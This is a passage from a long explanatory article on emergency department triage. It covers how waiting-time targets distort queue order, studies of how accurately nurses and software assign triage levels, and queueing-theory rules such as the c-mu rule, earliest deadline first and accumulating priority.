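Canada has no comparable national figures for each level because not every province has to report full data. Li and colleagues give a 90th percentile wait of 4.5 hours to see a doctor in Ontario, against a national goal of three. They also cite New Brunswick's auditor general, who found in 2025 that hospitals there met the benchmark wait between triage and a doctor's assessment only 34% of the time. For level 1 patients, who should be seen immediately, they met it 44% of the time.

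A department can miss many of its time limits and still rank patients correctly. In *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department* (2026), staff met the time standard for 23.8% of level 1 patients and 14.7% of level 2 patients, but for 74% to 90% of patients at the lower levels. Yet the most urgent patients waited least, with a mean of 38 minutes at level 1, 44 at level 2 and 81 at level 5, so the department largely had its patients in the right order. It missed the shortest limits most often because they were the hardest to meet. The researchers timed the wait to the doctor's first entry in the medical record, which probably exaggerates the delay for the sickest patients, since a doctor may not write anything while resuscitating someone.

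### From ranking tool to performance measure

A hospital can easily turn a maximum waiting time used for ranking into a performance measure, because the triage record already holds the patient's level and time of arrival. Managers can then publish and compare the share of patients seen within the limit. *The here and now*, from the Western Australian health service EMHS, reports the Australasian thresholds as "an overall indication of the effectiveness" of the state's emergency departments.

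The measure can reward poor ranking. Suppose a doctor becomes free when one category 3 patient has waited 28 minutes and another has waited 90. Seeing the newer patient first adds one to the on-time count, while seeing the other first adds nothing and probably makes the newer patient late as well. By the same logic, seeing a category 5 patient at 115 minutes improves the department's figures more than seeing a category 3 patient at 40. Once a patient has passed the limit, the measure gives staff no reason to hurry, although that patient's risk may still be rising. Nurses can also improve the figures by recording a less urgent level, as Murray and colleagues saw in Canada.

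Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Bienzeisler and colleagues thought it might also affect how doctors choose their next patient, and studied a software change at a hospital in Wolfsburg, Germany. During 2014, the emergency department's screens showed each patient's Manchester time target. From October 2015 to January 2016, new software instead listed patients in order of urgency, with a red flag for those past their time limit.

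| | Targets shown (2014) | Priority list (2015–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait, orange | 12 min | 10 min |
| Median wait, yellow | 26 min | 24 min |
| Median wait, green | 46 min | 50 min |
| Median wait, blue | 41 min | 67 min |
| Median wait, all triaged patients | 39 min | 41 min |
| Seen on time | 72.4% | 68.6% |

With the priority list, more urgent patients saw a doctor slightly sooner and the least urgent waited much longer, as a ranking scale intends. In 2014, blue patients had waited slightly less than green ones. But the share of patients seen on time fell, so managers who judged the department by that share alone would have concluded that it had got worse, while its doctors and its head thought that patient flow had improved.

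Bienzeisler and colleagues conclude that hospitals do better not to display the targets, but their evidence is thin. They had no control group, and the second period covered only autumn and winter, when more patients were in the department at once. Nurses also switched from paper to electronic charts and rated more patients as urgent, with the share rated orange rising from 0.6% to 1.8%.

The share of patients who went straight to a doctor without triage also fell, from 47% to 25%. This could explain the shorter waits for orange patients even if doctors did not change how they responded to targets. The hospital let urgent patients skip triage when it had staff free, so the few patients nurses rated orange in 2014 may mostly have arrived at busy times. Once more patients went through triage, the orange group would have included people who arrived when a doctor was available.

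A better test would have switched the display on and off in alternate periods. The researchers had this design in mind but could not carry it out, and the department's doctors refused to go back to the old software.

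## How accurately can nurses judge severity and predict resource need?

A criterion for ranking patients is useful only if a nurse can estimate it within a few minutes from a short history, vital signs and the patient's appearance. Researchers test this by comparing the triage levels that different nurses assign, or by checking those levels against a reference such as an expert panel's opinion, the treatment the patient later received, or whether the patient died.

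Agreement between nurses is easier to measure because it needs no correct answer. Researchers often express it as kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If two raters agree on a share $p_o$ of patients and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If agreement is low, some nurses must be wrong, but nurses who agree may still all be wrong. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, gave the same 30 written cases to 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals. The nurses agreed well with each other (0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure) but chose the correct level only 59.6% of the time.

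### The choice of reference

If triage is judged by whether patients die or need intensive care, a nurse who puts a patient with anaphylaxis at level 1 seems to have ranked the patient too high, although prompt adrenaline may be the reason for the good outcome. A patient with terminal cancer who waits safely and dies four days later would count as ranked too low.

*Accuracy of the Manchester Triage System in predicting need for time-critical treatment* (Fuller, Goodacre and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the usual reference standards, and adds that intensive care may not suit a patient who still needs urgent treatment. Death and intensive care mainly test whether nurses recognise severity. Treatment that has to start quickly is a better test of urgency, and the number of tests a patient has measures effort.

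Fuller and colleagues compared the Manchester levels of 3,714 adults at a Sheffield hospital in 2022 with four reference standards. For one of these, time-critical treatment, emergency doctors read the records and decided whether each patient had needed any treatment on a list that experts had agreed beforehand. The c-statistic in the table is the probability that a patient who had the outcome got a more urgent level than one who did not have it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

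| Reference | Patients with the outcome | c-statistic (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical care admission | 14 | 0.93 (0.87–0.98) |
| Time-critical treatment | 125 | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) |
| Death within 7 days | 57 | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) |
| Hospital admission | 856 | 0.66 (0.64–0.68) |

The same triage levels for the same patients look excellent or mediocre depending on the outcome used to check them. The Manchester group designed its scale to measure urgency, but its levels were best at identifying patients who went to critical care, and very few did. They were worst at predicting admission, which fits the 2011 Australasian review's conclusion that a triage level is a poor measure of workload.

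The result for time-critical treatment is less reassuring once staff have to decide which levels get priority. Red and orange together included 64 of the 125 patients who needed such treatment, a sensitivity of 51.2%. Another 44 were yellow, for which the 2006 manual sets a waiting limit of an hour, and 17 were green or blue. Giving yellow patients priority too would raise sensitivity to 86.4%, but about 45% of the whole sample would then have priority, and only one in 15 of those would need time-critical treatment. The study left out patients whose treatment began before a nurse had recorded a level. Many of them were probably obvious emergencies, so nurses may do somewhat better in practice.

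Even small differences in a reference can change the result. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017) covered 288,663 patients at two hospitals in Rotterdam and one in the Lisbon area. Its reference had three classes of urgency. The top class included patients who had very abnormal vital signs, died in the department, went to intensive care, or had emergency surgery within four hours. Between 47% and 87% of the adults in this class received a red or orange rating, depending on the hospital.

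The Portuguese hospital did best, but it had no data on emergency surgery or on admission to high care, a step below intensive care. Patients whom the Dutch hospitals would have put in the top class for those reasons therefore could not count as misses at the Portuguese hospital. When the researchers used only death in the department or admission to intensive care, which all three hospitals recorded, the range for adults narrowed to 80–86%. Against the three-class reference, nurses ranked 27% to 44% of adults too high and 6% to 14% too low. The scale performed worst in the oldest patients at all three hospitals.

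According to Fuller and colleagues, two systematic reviews from 2019 (Zachariasse and others; Hinson and others) show that the Manchester scale predicts death, intensive care and hospital admission moderately to well. These outcomes mostly reflect severity, so the reviews are weaker evidence that the scale measures how long patients can wait.

### Where the 59% and 43% come from

The Emergency Nurses Association's 2023 handbook to the Emergency Severity Index gives nurses' accuracy as 59% in choosing a level and about 43% at decision point B, where they look for high-risk patients. Both figures need some interpretation.

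The association cites two papers for the 59%, the Swiss study by Jordi and colleagues and a 2018 paper by Mistry and others. The handbook's reference list gives the Mistry paper as a study of nurses' opinions of the index in the United Arab Emirates, but the figure seems to come from a different paper that Mistry's group published that year. *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) cites that other paper for an accuracy of 59.2% in a classroom-like setting. Accuracy was similar when 423 Swedish nurses rated written cases on the Canadian scale. About 58% of their ratings were accurate, according to *Knowledge, Awareness, and Understanding of Pediatric Triage Among Nursing Officers in India*.

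The Swiss nurses had an hour for 30 cases and could consult a printed copy of the algorithm. They couldn't see or question a patient, and Jordi and colleagues doubt that written cases are the best way to judge nurses' skills. The overall figure also depends on the mix of cases. Nurses were least accurate on level 1 cases, which made up six of the 30 but only 0.6% of visits in a much larger American study. If their accuracy at each level stayed the same, they would be right about 68% of the time on the American study's mix of levels. Neither experience nor postgraduate training made a significant difference to accuracy. Of the nurses, 78% felt confident in their answers.

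The association attributes the 43% to the 2021 paper by Ivanov and colleagues, whose 2020 preprint gives 41.4%. For that study, three clinicians reviewed a random sample of 800 triage records from two American hospitals and chose a level for each patient without seeing the nurse's choice. They settled disagreements by discussion and dropped 71 records because information was missing or they could not agree. The table compares the nurses in both studies with the software that Ivanov and colleagues tested.

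| Correct level | Swiss nurses, written cases | American nurses, patient records | Software, same records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | 47.8% | 41.4% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 76.9% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 63.2% | 22.8% | 50.0% |
| All | 59.6% | 59.8% | 75.9% |

The 41.4% is the share of the panel's level 2 patients whom nurses also put at level 2. It measures how many high-risk patients nurses recognise, not how often they are right at decision point B, where they must also recognise patients who are not high-risk. They rated only 7.9% of the panel's level 3 patients too high. Across levels 2 and 3, nurses put about 75% of patients on the correct side of the line between them. Most of their errors were in the dangerous direction, though, because they gave 57.9% of the level 2 patients a less urgent level.

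The panel's "correct" level is also uncertain, since its members, working alone, matched it in only 72% to 78% of cases. The panel worked from written records, whereas the nurses had seen the patients and may have had reasons they did not write down. Nurses may also have given some low ratings because the department was full, not because they misjudged the patient.

### Five million visits

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, used records of real visits instead of written cases. They studied 5,315,176 adult visits to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system, between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency doctors and three nurses wrote rules that classify each visit from its electronic record, using the treatments the patient received and the number of resources used. Pairs of clinicians checked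 200 records and agreed with the rules 96% of the time.

By these rules, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, with undertriage in 3.3% and overtriage in 28.9%. Earlier studies of the index found total error rates from 12% to 45%, depending on how they defined an error.

The undertriage rate was only 3.3% partly because few patients need critical treatment. Nurses had put 65.9% of those who did at level 1 or 2, so they missed about a third. Some of the missed patients probably became critically ill only after triage, and Sax and colleagues could not fully allow for this. Undertriage was about three times as common at some departments as at others. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to get too low a level.

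The overtriage rate reflects the resources patients used more than the danger they were in. The rules count a level 2 or level 3 patient as overtriaged if the visit used fewer than two resources, but the index assigns level 2 because of danger, whatever resources the patient needs. A health worker with a needle injury who has a blood test and takes tablets is correctly at level 2 but uses only one resource, and so counts as overtriaged. The records also did not reliably capture specialist consultations or simple procedures such as stitching, so a patient who needed stitches and an X-ray would seem to have used one resource instead of two.

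The rules can overstate undertriage too. They set level 1 as the correct level for any patient who goes to the cardiac catheterisation laboratory, where doctors can open a blocked artery, within an hour of arrival. If the patient's circulation is stable, the Emergency Nurses Association considers this a diagnostic step and therefore not a reason for level 1.

This affects a second study of the same hospitals, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), which applied the rules to 5,929 patients with a major heart attack, a tear in the wall of the aorta, or bleeding around the brain. The rules classed 36.7% of them as undertriaged, but nurses had put only 20.8% at level 3 or below, so many of the supposedly undertriaged patients were at level 2.

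The study also measured how undertriage delayed care for these patients. For those with a torn aorta, doctors ordered the CT scan 8.9 minutes later and drugs to slow the heart 17.6 minutes later than for correctly triaged patients. For those with bleeding around the brain, doctors ordered the scan only 2.4 minutes later but drugs to lower blood pressure 33.3 minutes later. For heart attacks, the differences were under a minute. Triage nurses at these hospitals follow a protocol for rapid electrocardiograms, which made their estimate of danger less important. The typical time to the electrocardiogram order was under five minutes whether or not the triage level was right.

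### Predicting the number of resources

da Silva, Emi and colleagues (2017), in *Emergency Severity Index*, compared the number of resources that nurses predicted with the number actually used for 538 adults at an outpatient emergency unit in São Paulo. The unit used an adapted version of the index that did not count most injections.

| Nurse's prediction | Used none | Used one | Used two or more |
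|---|---|---|---|
| None (5 patients) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| One (145 patients) | 80 | 56 | 9 |
| Two or more (388 patients) | 31 | 70 | 287 |

The prediction was right for 64.7% of patients, compared with about 70% in an American study that da Silva and colleagues cite. That is only about 10 percentage points better than predicting two or more resources for everyone, which would have been right for the 55% of patients who used that many. Kappa was 0.34. The 388 patients in the bottom row seem to include 60 at level 2, for whom the index does not require a resource count.

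Nearly all the errors were overestimates. A third of patients used fewer resources than the nurse expected, and only 1.7% used more. Of the 116 patients who needed only an examination and simple care, nurses had predicted this for five. The much larger Kaiser study had a similar result. Among patients who used at most one resource and had no critical treatment, nurses had assigned only half to level 4 or 5.

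Resource need is hard for nurses to predict partly because it depends on a doctor's decisions. Sax and colleagues cite evidence that emergency doctors can differ twofold in how many resources they use and how often they admit patients. In the American records, even the members of the expert panel, working alone, matched the final answer for only 47% to 57% of level 5 patients.

Early studies of the index found that the resource count is related to admission and death. It is also related to length of stay, partly because the designers left out quick items. But knowing that a patient will need several tests does little to help a nurse identify who is in danger in the large middle group, level 3. That level covered 61.4% of the Kaiser visits, and fewer than 2% of those patients went on to need critical treatment.

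### Software as a triage nurse

KATE, the software in the study by Ivanov and colleagues, estimates a patient's level from the triage record, including the nurse's free-text notes. It was trained on about 147,000 visits and matched the panel in 75.9% of the test records, compared with 59.8% for nurses. The gap was widest at level 2, where KATE recognised 80% of patients and nurses recognised 41.4%. KATE also rated slightly fewer level 3 patients too high than the nurses did, so it did not achieve this by rating everyone as urgent.

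Some of this advantage comes from how the researchers trained and tested the software. The study's clinicians had reviewed 19,652 of the training records, mostly those where the software and the nurse disagreed, and had changed the nurse's level in 59% of them. KATE therefore learned from the judgement of the same small team that later decided the correct answers in the test. The corrections improved its accuracy at level 2 by about 17%. KATE and the panel both worked only from the written record. Mednition, which makes KATE, paid for the study, and two of the researchers later contributed to the handbook that cites it.

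The comparison using hospital admissions is more persuasive because it does not depend on the panel. Of the patients in the test records who were later admitted, nurses had put 36% at level 1 or 2 and KATE put 60%. Admission is an imperfect sign of danger, but KATE had no information about who was admitted. Ivanov and colleagues did not test whether nurses would follow KATE's advice, or whether following it would help patients.

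Software can also point out facts that a nurse has no time to look up. In the Kaiser study, patients taking insulin or a related diabetes drug were 30% more likely to be given too low an urgency level. About half of the level 3 patients who went on to need critical drugs got concentrated glucose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. Sax and colleagues suggest that a flag in the record could warn the triage nurse about such patients.

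Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024), in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, tested whether a general-purpose language model could read two patients' written histories and pick the one with the more urgent level on the index. It was right for 89% of 10,000 pairs, and did about as well as a doctor on a sample of 500. This task is simpler than choosing one of five levels, and guessing would be right for half of the pairs, so the 89% is not comparable with accuracy figures for choosing a level. But picking the more urgent of two patients is closer to what a queue requires. Williams and colleagues did not compare the model with triage nurses, and newer models may do better.

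### Which quantity can nurses estimate best?

Severity is the easiest of the three to estimate when its signs are already present, because a nurse can measure much of the patient's current condition directly from pulse, breathing and consciousness. Estimating urgency also requires predicting what waiting will do to the patient, and estimating effort requires predicting what a doctor will order. In line with this, nurses using the Manchester scale identified at least 80% of the adults who died in the department or went to intensive care in the Dutch and Portuguese hospitals, but only about half of those who needed time-critical treatment in Sheffield.

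It is harder to tell whether nurses judge urgency or resource need more accurately. The São Paulo figures convert to a c-statistic of about 0.78 for distinguishing patients who used two or more resources from those who used fewer, almost the same as the Sheffield figure of 0.80 for time-critical treatment. But the two studies had very different patients, and a nurse's prediction may influence what the doctor orders, which would make the prediction look more accurate than it was.

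Even if nurses estimate urgency and resource need equally well, errors about urgency can do more harm. A nurse who expects too many tests may send someone with a minor problem to the main department, where they take up a bed, but missing a torn aorta leaves a patient waiting for a scan while the risk of death rises.

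## In what order should a queue be served to keep harm low?

The best order depends on how harm grows while each case waits. If it grows steadily, staff should weigh the harm that each further minute of waiting adds against the time the case will take to treat. If a case will come to serious harm at a known time, that deadline matters more. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a rule for each pattern.

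| How harm grows | Whom to serve next | Triage criteria behind the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily | Highest delay cost divided by treatment time (the c-mu rule) | Avoidable harm, urgency and effort |
| Hardly at all until a deadline | Earliest deadline | Urgency, as a time limit |
| Faster the longer the wait | As in the c-mu rule, with the delay cost at the present moment (the generalised c-mu rule) | Avoidable harm, urgency, time already waited and effort |
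| Faster the longer the wait, where treatments take about equally long | Highest priority score, which rises with waiting at a speed set by the triage level | Urgency level and time already waited |

Under all of these rules, severity raises priority only to the extent that prompt treatment can still prevent harm. Delay therefore does almost no harm to the patient with terminal cancer and no new symptoms.

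### Steady harm and the c-mu rule

Take one clinician and two cases, $i$ and $j$, next to each other in the queue. Their delay costs are $c_i$ and $c_j$ per minute, and their treatments take $s_i$ and $s_j$ minutes. Swapping them changes nothing for anyone else, because the pair takes $s_i + s_j$ minutes in either order. If $i$ goes first, $j$ waits an extra $s_i$ minutes, which adds $c_j s_i$ of harm. If $j$ goes first, $i$ waits an extra $s_j$ minutes, which adds $c_i s_j$. So $i$ should go first when

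$$c_i s_j > c_j s_i, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{c_i}{s_i} > \frac{c_j}{s_j}.$$

Any order that breaks this condition has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair reduces the total harm. The best order therefore runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. Queueing theorists write the service rate $1/s$ as $\mu$ (mu), so the ratio becomes $c\mu$, which gives the rule its name.

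Three cases show how much the order can matter:

| Case | Harm per hour of waiting | Treatment time | Ratio (harm per hour, divided by hours of treatment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 units | 60 minutes | 6 |
| B | 3 units | 10 minutes | 18 |
| C | 1 unit | 5 minutes | 12 |

In the order A, B, C, case B waits an hour, which adds 3 units of harm, and case C waits 70 minutes, which adds about 1.2, for a total of about 4.2 units before treatment starts. In the order B, C, A, case C waits 10 minutes, which adds about 0.2 units, and case A waits 15 minutes, which adds 1.5, for a total of about 1.7. Case A goes last even though it deteriorates fastest, because treating it first delays the other two by an hour, while treating them first delays A by only 15 minutes. If harm continued until each treatment ended, every order would add the same 6.6 units, and B, C, A would still be best.

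The estimates do not need to be precise. Taking C before B would add less than 0.1 units of harm compared with the best order, because their ratios are fairly close and both treatments are short. Mistakes with long treatments, such as putting A first, add more harm.

The ratio also brings the three triage criteria together. If a case will suffer an avoidable harm $H$ that builds up evenly over $T$ minutes, its delay cost is $H/T$ and its ratio is

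$$\frac{H}{T\,s}.$$

A case moves up the queue if more harm can be avoided, if the harm would come sooner, or if treatment is shorter. Greater expected effort therefore lowers a case's priority, whereas in the Emergency Severity Index it raises it. A need for tests can still raise priority if it suggests hidden danger, because waiting would then do more harm. If one doctor serves everyone and a level 3 patient takes six times as long to treat as a level 5 patient, the c-mu rule puts the level 3 patient first only if each minute of waiting does them more than six times as much harm.

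Military surgeons had the idea long before mathematicians formalised it. *Complexity-Augmented Triage* (Saghafian, Hopp and colleagues, 2014) quotes a 1917 manual on war wounds, which advised that an urgent case needing a long operation might have to wait while a dozen quicker ones got care. According to *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1994), Smith seems to have been the first to suggest that the c-mu rule was best when everyone is in the queue at the start. Cox and Smith later proved it for customers who arrive at random.

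However, the rule minimises total harm regardless of who bears it. If another case like B arrived every ten minutes, A would never be treated. Each decision to put B first would still reduce total harm, since it would spare B 3 units of harm and add 1 unit to A's. In reality, few patients deteriorate at a constant rate for hours.

### Deadlines

Suppose that case A will die unless treatment begins in less than five minutes. B's treatment takes ten minutes and C's takes five, so A survives only if treated first, and the total harm is again about 4.2 units. If A were left to die, A's harm before death and C's short wait would total only about 0.7 units, not counting the death itself. Treating A first therefore keeps total harm lower as long as the death counts for more than 3.5 units, the harm A would accrue in 35 minutes of ordinary waiting.

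The c-mu rule fails here because it uses A's initial rate of harm from delay, which averages 6 units an hour and does not reflect what happens at five minutes. A nurse who knows only how fast a patient is getting worse does not know enough to decide the order.

The choice is less harsh if staff can divide A's treatment. Suppose the first five minutes stop the harm, as an adrenaline injection may do in anaphylaxis, and the other 55 can wait. The clinician can then treat A for five minutes, see B and C, and return to A. B waits 5 minutes and C waits 15, for a total harm of 0.5 units. The urgent part of a long treatment may be short, so staff often need to rank the next step in each patient's care rather than the whole treatment.

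When every case has a deadline, the classic rule is to serve the earliest deadline first, which J. R. Jackson set out in 1955 for factory production. The swapping argument works here too. Suppose a case with a later deadline is just ahead of one with an earlier deadline. If they swap places, the case with the earlier deadline finishes sooner. The other case now finishes when the earlier-deadline case would have finished, but it is less late than that case would have been, because its deadline is later. Such a swap therefore never increases the longest overrun in the queue.

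Jackson's rule, which serves the earliest deadline first, is closest among the triage criteria to urgency as the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales use it. But the rule concerns deadlines for finishing, while maximum waiting times limit when treatment should begin. Suppose one patient must start within 5 minutes and needs an hour of treatment, and another must start within 10 minutes and needs 2 minutes. If a single doctor goes by the waiting limits, the second patient starts 50 minutes late. In the reverse order, both start on time. The correct ranking adds treatment time to the waiting limit and serves the lowest total first. The totals here are 65 minutes for the first patient and 12 for the second. Treatment time therefore matters even when the only aim is to start everyone on time, although it matters less where several doctors work and one of them will soon be free.

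The rule can also do badly when there is no time to meet every deadline. Suppose one case takes an hour and must be finished within 60 minutes, and six others take ten minutes each and must be finished within 70. Serving the earliest deadline first finishes the long case on time, but five of the six short ones are late, by up to 50 minutes. Serving the short cases first finishes all six on time and leaves only the long case late, by an hour. If missing a deadline is only annoying, the first order may be fairer because its longest overrun is shorter. If missing a deadline is fatal, the second order is better because one patient dies instead of five.

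An overloaded clinician therefore needs to know each case's deadline, how much harm missing it would cause, and how long the case will take.

### Harm that accelerates

Many conditions lie between steady harm and a sudden deadline, with each further minute doing more damage than the last. Van Mieghem extended the c-mu rule to such cases. Let $c_k(a)$ be the delay cost per minute of a class $k$ case that has already waited $a$ minutes. Whenever the server becomes free, the generalised rule is to compute

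$$\mu_k\, c_k(a_k)$$

for the longest-waiting case in each class, and to serve the case with the highest value.

For example, patient P accrues 3 units of harm an hour throughout. Patient Q arrives at the same time and accrues no harm at first, but Q's rate rises by 1 unit an hour for every ten minutes of waiting. If both need equally long treatments, Q should overtake P after half an hour. If Q's treatment takes twice as long, Q should overtake P only after an hour. Unlike the plain c-mu rule, this rule accounts for time already waited, so patients are less likely to wait indefinitely.

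Van Mieghem proved that the rule comes close to the lowest possible total harm when the system runs near full capacity, if the harm from delay never falls as the wait grows. The result also holds with several identical servers. *Dynamic scheduling with convex delay costs revisited* adds that other rules can do better in normal traffic. This is a modest limitation for emergency departments, since the order matters most when they are crowded.

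The proof's assumption about how harm grows with waiting is more of a problem. After a stroke or heart attack, much of the tissue at risk may be lost early, so a minute late in the wait can matter less than a minute near the beginning. The proof does not cover that pattern, and always taking the longest-waiting patient in a class could then be the wrong choice. For most medical conditions, as the evidence on waiting limits showed, researchers do not know how harm grows with waiting.

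Van Mieghem treats a due date as the point where the harm from waiting begins to climb steeply. If waiting does no harm before the due date, the case scores zero until then, and staff following the rule would turn to it only once it was late. That matters little if treatments are short compared with the usual wait and the first minutes of lateness do little harm. But case A has a fatal deadline, so its treatment would come too late.

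### How strict priority strands the lowest level

Serving every level 2 patient before any level 3 patient, and so on down the scale, is strict priority. The effect on the bottom level follows from a formula that Saghafian and colleagues take from Cobham's work of 1954. If patients arrive at random and one doctor finishes each treatment before starting the next, the average wait of priority class $k$ is

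$$W_k = \frac{R}{(1-\sigma_{k-1})(1-\sigma_k)}.$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the share of the doctor's time that class $k$ and all higher classes take up, with $\sigma_0 = 0$. $R$ is the average time a new arrival waits for the doctor to finish with the current patient, counting zero if the doctor is free. Both brackets get closer to zero for lower classes, so the wait grows very quickly.

The table gives the average waits for three classes of patients, whose treatment times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes. In the busier department, the top two classes each take up 35% of the doctor's time instead of 30%, while the bottom class stays at 20%.

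| | Doctor busy 80% of the time | Doctor busy 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Top class | 23 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Middle class | 57 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Bottom class | 200 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Everyone, in order of arrival | 80 minutes | 180 minutes |

In the busier department, the bottom class's average wait triples to ten hours, even though that class brings no more work, while the top class waits five minutes longer. If the higher classes filled all of the doctor's time, the bottom class would never be seen. The formula assumes that the department runs at the same pace indefinitely, but Saghafian and colleagues note that emergency departments generally clear overnight. In practice, a bottom-class patient who keeps being passed over usually waits until the evening rush ends.

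Serving these patients in any other order that ignores treatment length would also give an overall average wait of 80 minutes at the lower load and 180 minutes at the higher one. Staff can reduce the average by taking short treatments first, so it helps to know the expected effort for each patient.

### Priority that accumulates with waiting

In 1964 Leonard Kleinrock, working on computer job scheduling, proposed a way to rank classes of customers without leaving the lowest class waiting indefinitely. Each customer's priority starts at zero on arrival and grows with time, faster for more urgent classes. A customer in class $i$ who has waited $w$ minutes has priority $b_i w$, where $b_i$ is the rate at which that class gains priority, and the server serves the customer with the highest priority.

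*Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue* (Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins, 2013) gives an example in which high-class customers gain 1 point per unit of time and low-class customers gain half a point. A low-class customer who has waited 11 units has 5.5 points and is served before a high-class customer who has waited 4 units and has 4 points. Later, a high-class customer who has waited 6 units is served before a low-class customer who has waited 8 units and has 4 points. If treatments take about equally long, serving the customer with the most points is the generalised c-mu rule for harm whose rate grows in proportion to the wait.

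Kleinrock showed that by choosing the rates, a manager can set the ratios between the classes' average waits anywhere within the range that strict priority allows. The length of the waits still depends on how busy the queue is, so no choice of rates will produce a 30-minute average in an overloaded department. Stanford and colleagues worked out the full distribution of waits for each class, because the Canadian and Australasian targets concern the share of patients seen within a time limit.

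A hospital could set the rates so that a patient's priority is the share of their level's waiting limit already used. Under the Canadian limits, a level 5 patient who has waited 100 minutes has used 83% of a 120-minute limit and would go ahead of a level 3 patient who has waited 20 minutes and used 67% of a 30-minute limit. The Canadian group's 1998 rule did the same thing in steps, by moving patients up a level once they had waited past their limit.

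In its simplest form the method is unsafe for emergency patients. Everyone starts at zero, so a patient arriving with a stroke would rank below someone who had waited five minutes with a sprain. The usual remedy is to give patients in more urgent classes a higher starting score. Stanford and colleagues describe a simulation by Hay and others that set starting scores by class and then raised them with time. It matched the behaviour of a real emergency department better than strict priority did. Another variant delays the growth of priority for the less urgent class. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (Bilodeau and Stanford, 2020) calculates the more urgent class's average wait under this variant.

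### How Vancouver's departments trade level against waiting

Staff in some hospitals already take waiting time into account, without a formula. *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*, by Ding, Park and colleagues, covers more than 186,000 admissions to the four largest emergency departments in metropolitan Vancouver between April 2013 and November 2014. All four used the Canadian scale, which ranks patients but doesn't specify whom to call next. A senior nurse or administrator usually decided, sometimes with input from a doctor.

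Each time a doctor could take a new patient, the researchers compared the person chosen with everyone else waiting. From these choices, they estimated how much weight staff gave to triage level, waiting time, complaint and other characteristics. They covered only levels 2 and 3, because level 1 patients were treated immediately and levels 4 and 5 had a separate fast track.

Staff often departed from two obvious rules: serve the more urgent level first and, within a level, serve the longest-waiting patient first. They passed over the longest-waiting patient in 39.7% of choices within level 2 and 52.8% within level 3. When both levels were waiting, they chose a level 3 patient 57.1% of the time, but there were usually more level 3 patients to choose from, because the departments had about three times as many of them as level 2 patients. Other things being equal, staff preferred level 2. At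 one hospital, the odds of choosing a newly arrived level 2 patient were about 4.5 times those for a newly arrived level 3 patient.

Waiting raised a patient's priority quickly at first and then hardly at all. The change came after an average of about 13 minutes at level 2 and 19 minutes at level 3. At one hospital, each extra minute before that point raised a level 2 patient's odds of being next by about 35%, and each extra minute after it raised them by 0.1%. More than three-quarters of the observations at each level came after the change, so most of the time extra waiting barely raised a patient's priority. At another hospital, a typical level 3 patient had to wait 90 minutes to have the same priority as a level 2 patient who had waited five.

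Ding and colleagues think the Canadian targets of 15 and 30 minutes may explain the bend. Eric Park, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that doctors may unconsciously prefer patients who are still within the target. This explanation fits level 2 well but level 3 less well, because the level 3 bend came at 18 to 20 minutes in all four departments, well before the 30-minute target. The study also had no comparison group of hospitals without targets. Whatever the cause, patients who had already waited too long gained little priority for it, which is nearly the opposite of what they would need if harm accelerates with waiting.

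Ding and colleagues also tested whether staff considered how long treatment would take. In all four departments, the model without treatment time best fitted staff's choices. This is limited evidence that staff ignored treatment time, because the recorded times seem to run from selection to departure. They averaged about seven hours at level 2, most of which is unlikely to be a doctor's work. Staff did take effort into account at the end of a doctor's shift, when they tended to pick easier patients, but the main analysis excluded those choices.

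The Vancouver estimates describe the weight staff gave to waiting, as implied by their behaviour. They do not measure harm to patients, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the pattern is clinically appropriate.

### Adding complexity to urgency

What would change if staff did count effort? Saghafian and colleagues proposed that triage nurses answer one more question about patients at levels 2 and 3, who made up about 80% of patients at the University of Michigan's emergency department. A patient is simple if one encounter with a doctor will probably be enough, and complex if it will take two or more. Nurses already judge urgency, so this produces four groups. Using a version of the c-mu rule that allows for triage errors, the researchers ranked them in this order:

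1. urgent and simple;
2. urgent and complex;
3. non-urgent and simple;
4. non-urgent and complex.

Urgency comes first because risk differs much more between urgent and non-urgent patients than treatment time does between simple and complex ones. Treatment time decides the order only between patients of similar urgency.

Saghafian and colleagues also ranked the patients a doctor is already treating. The doctor should multiply each patient's risk by the chance that the next visit will be the last one needed, then divide by that visit's expected length. They prove this with the same kind of swapping argument as the basic rule. Under their assumptions, it also never helps to keep a doctor idle in case someone more urgent arrives. That result depends on harm building up at a steady rate, and it could fail where new arrivals have deadlines like case A's.

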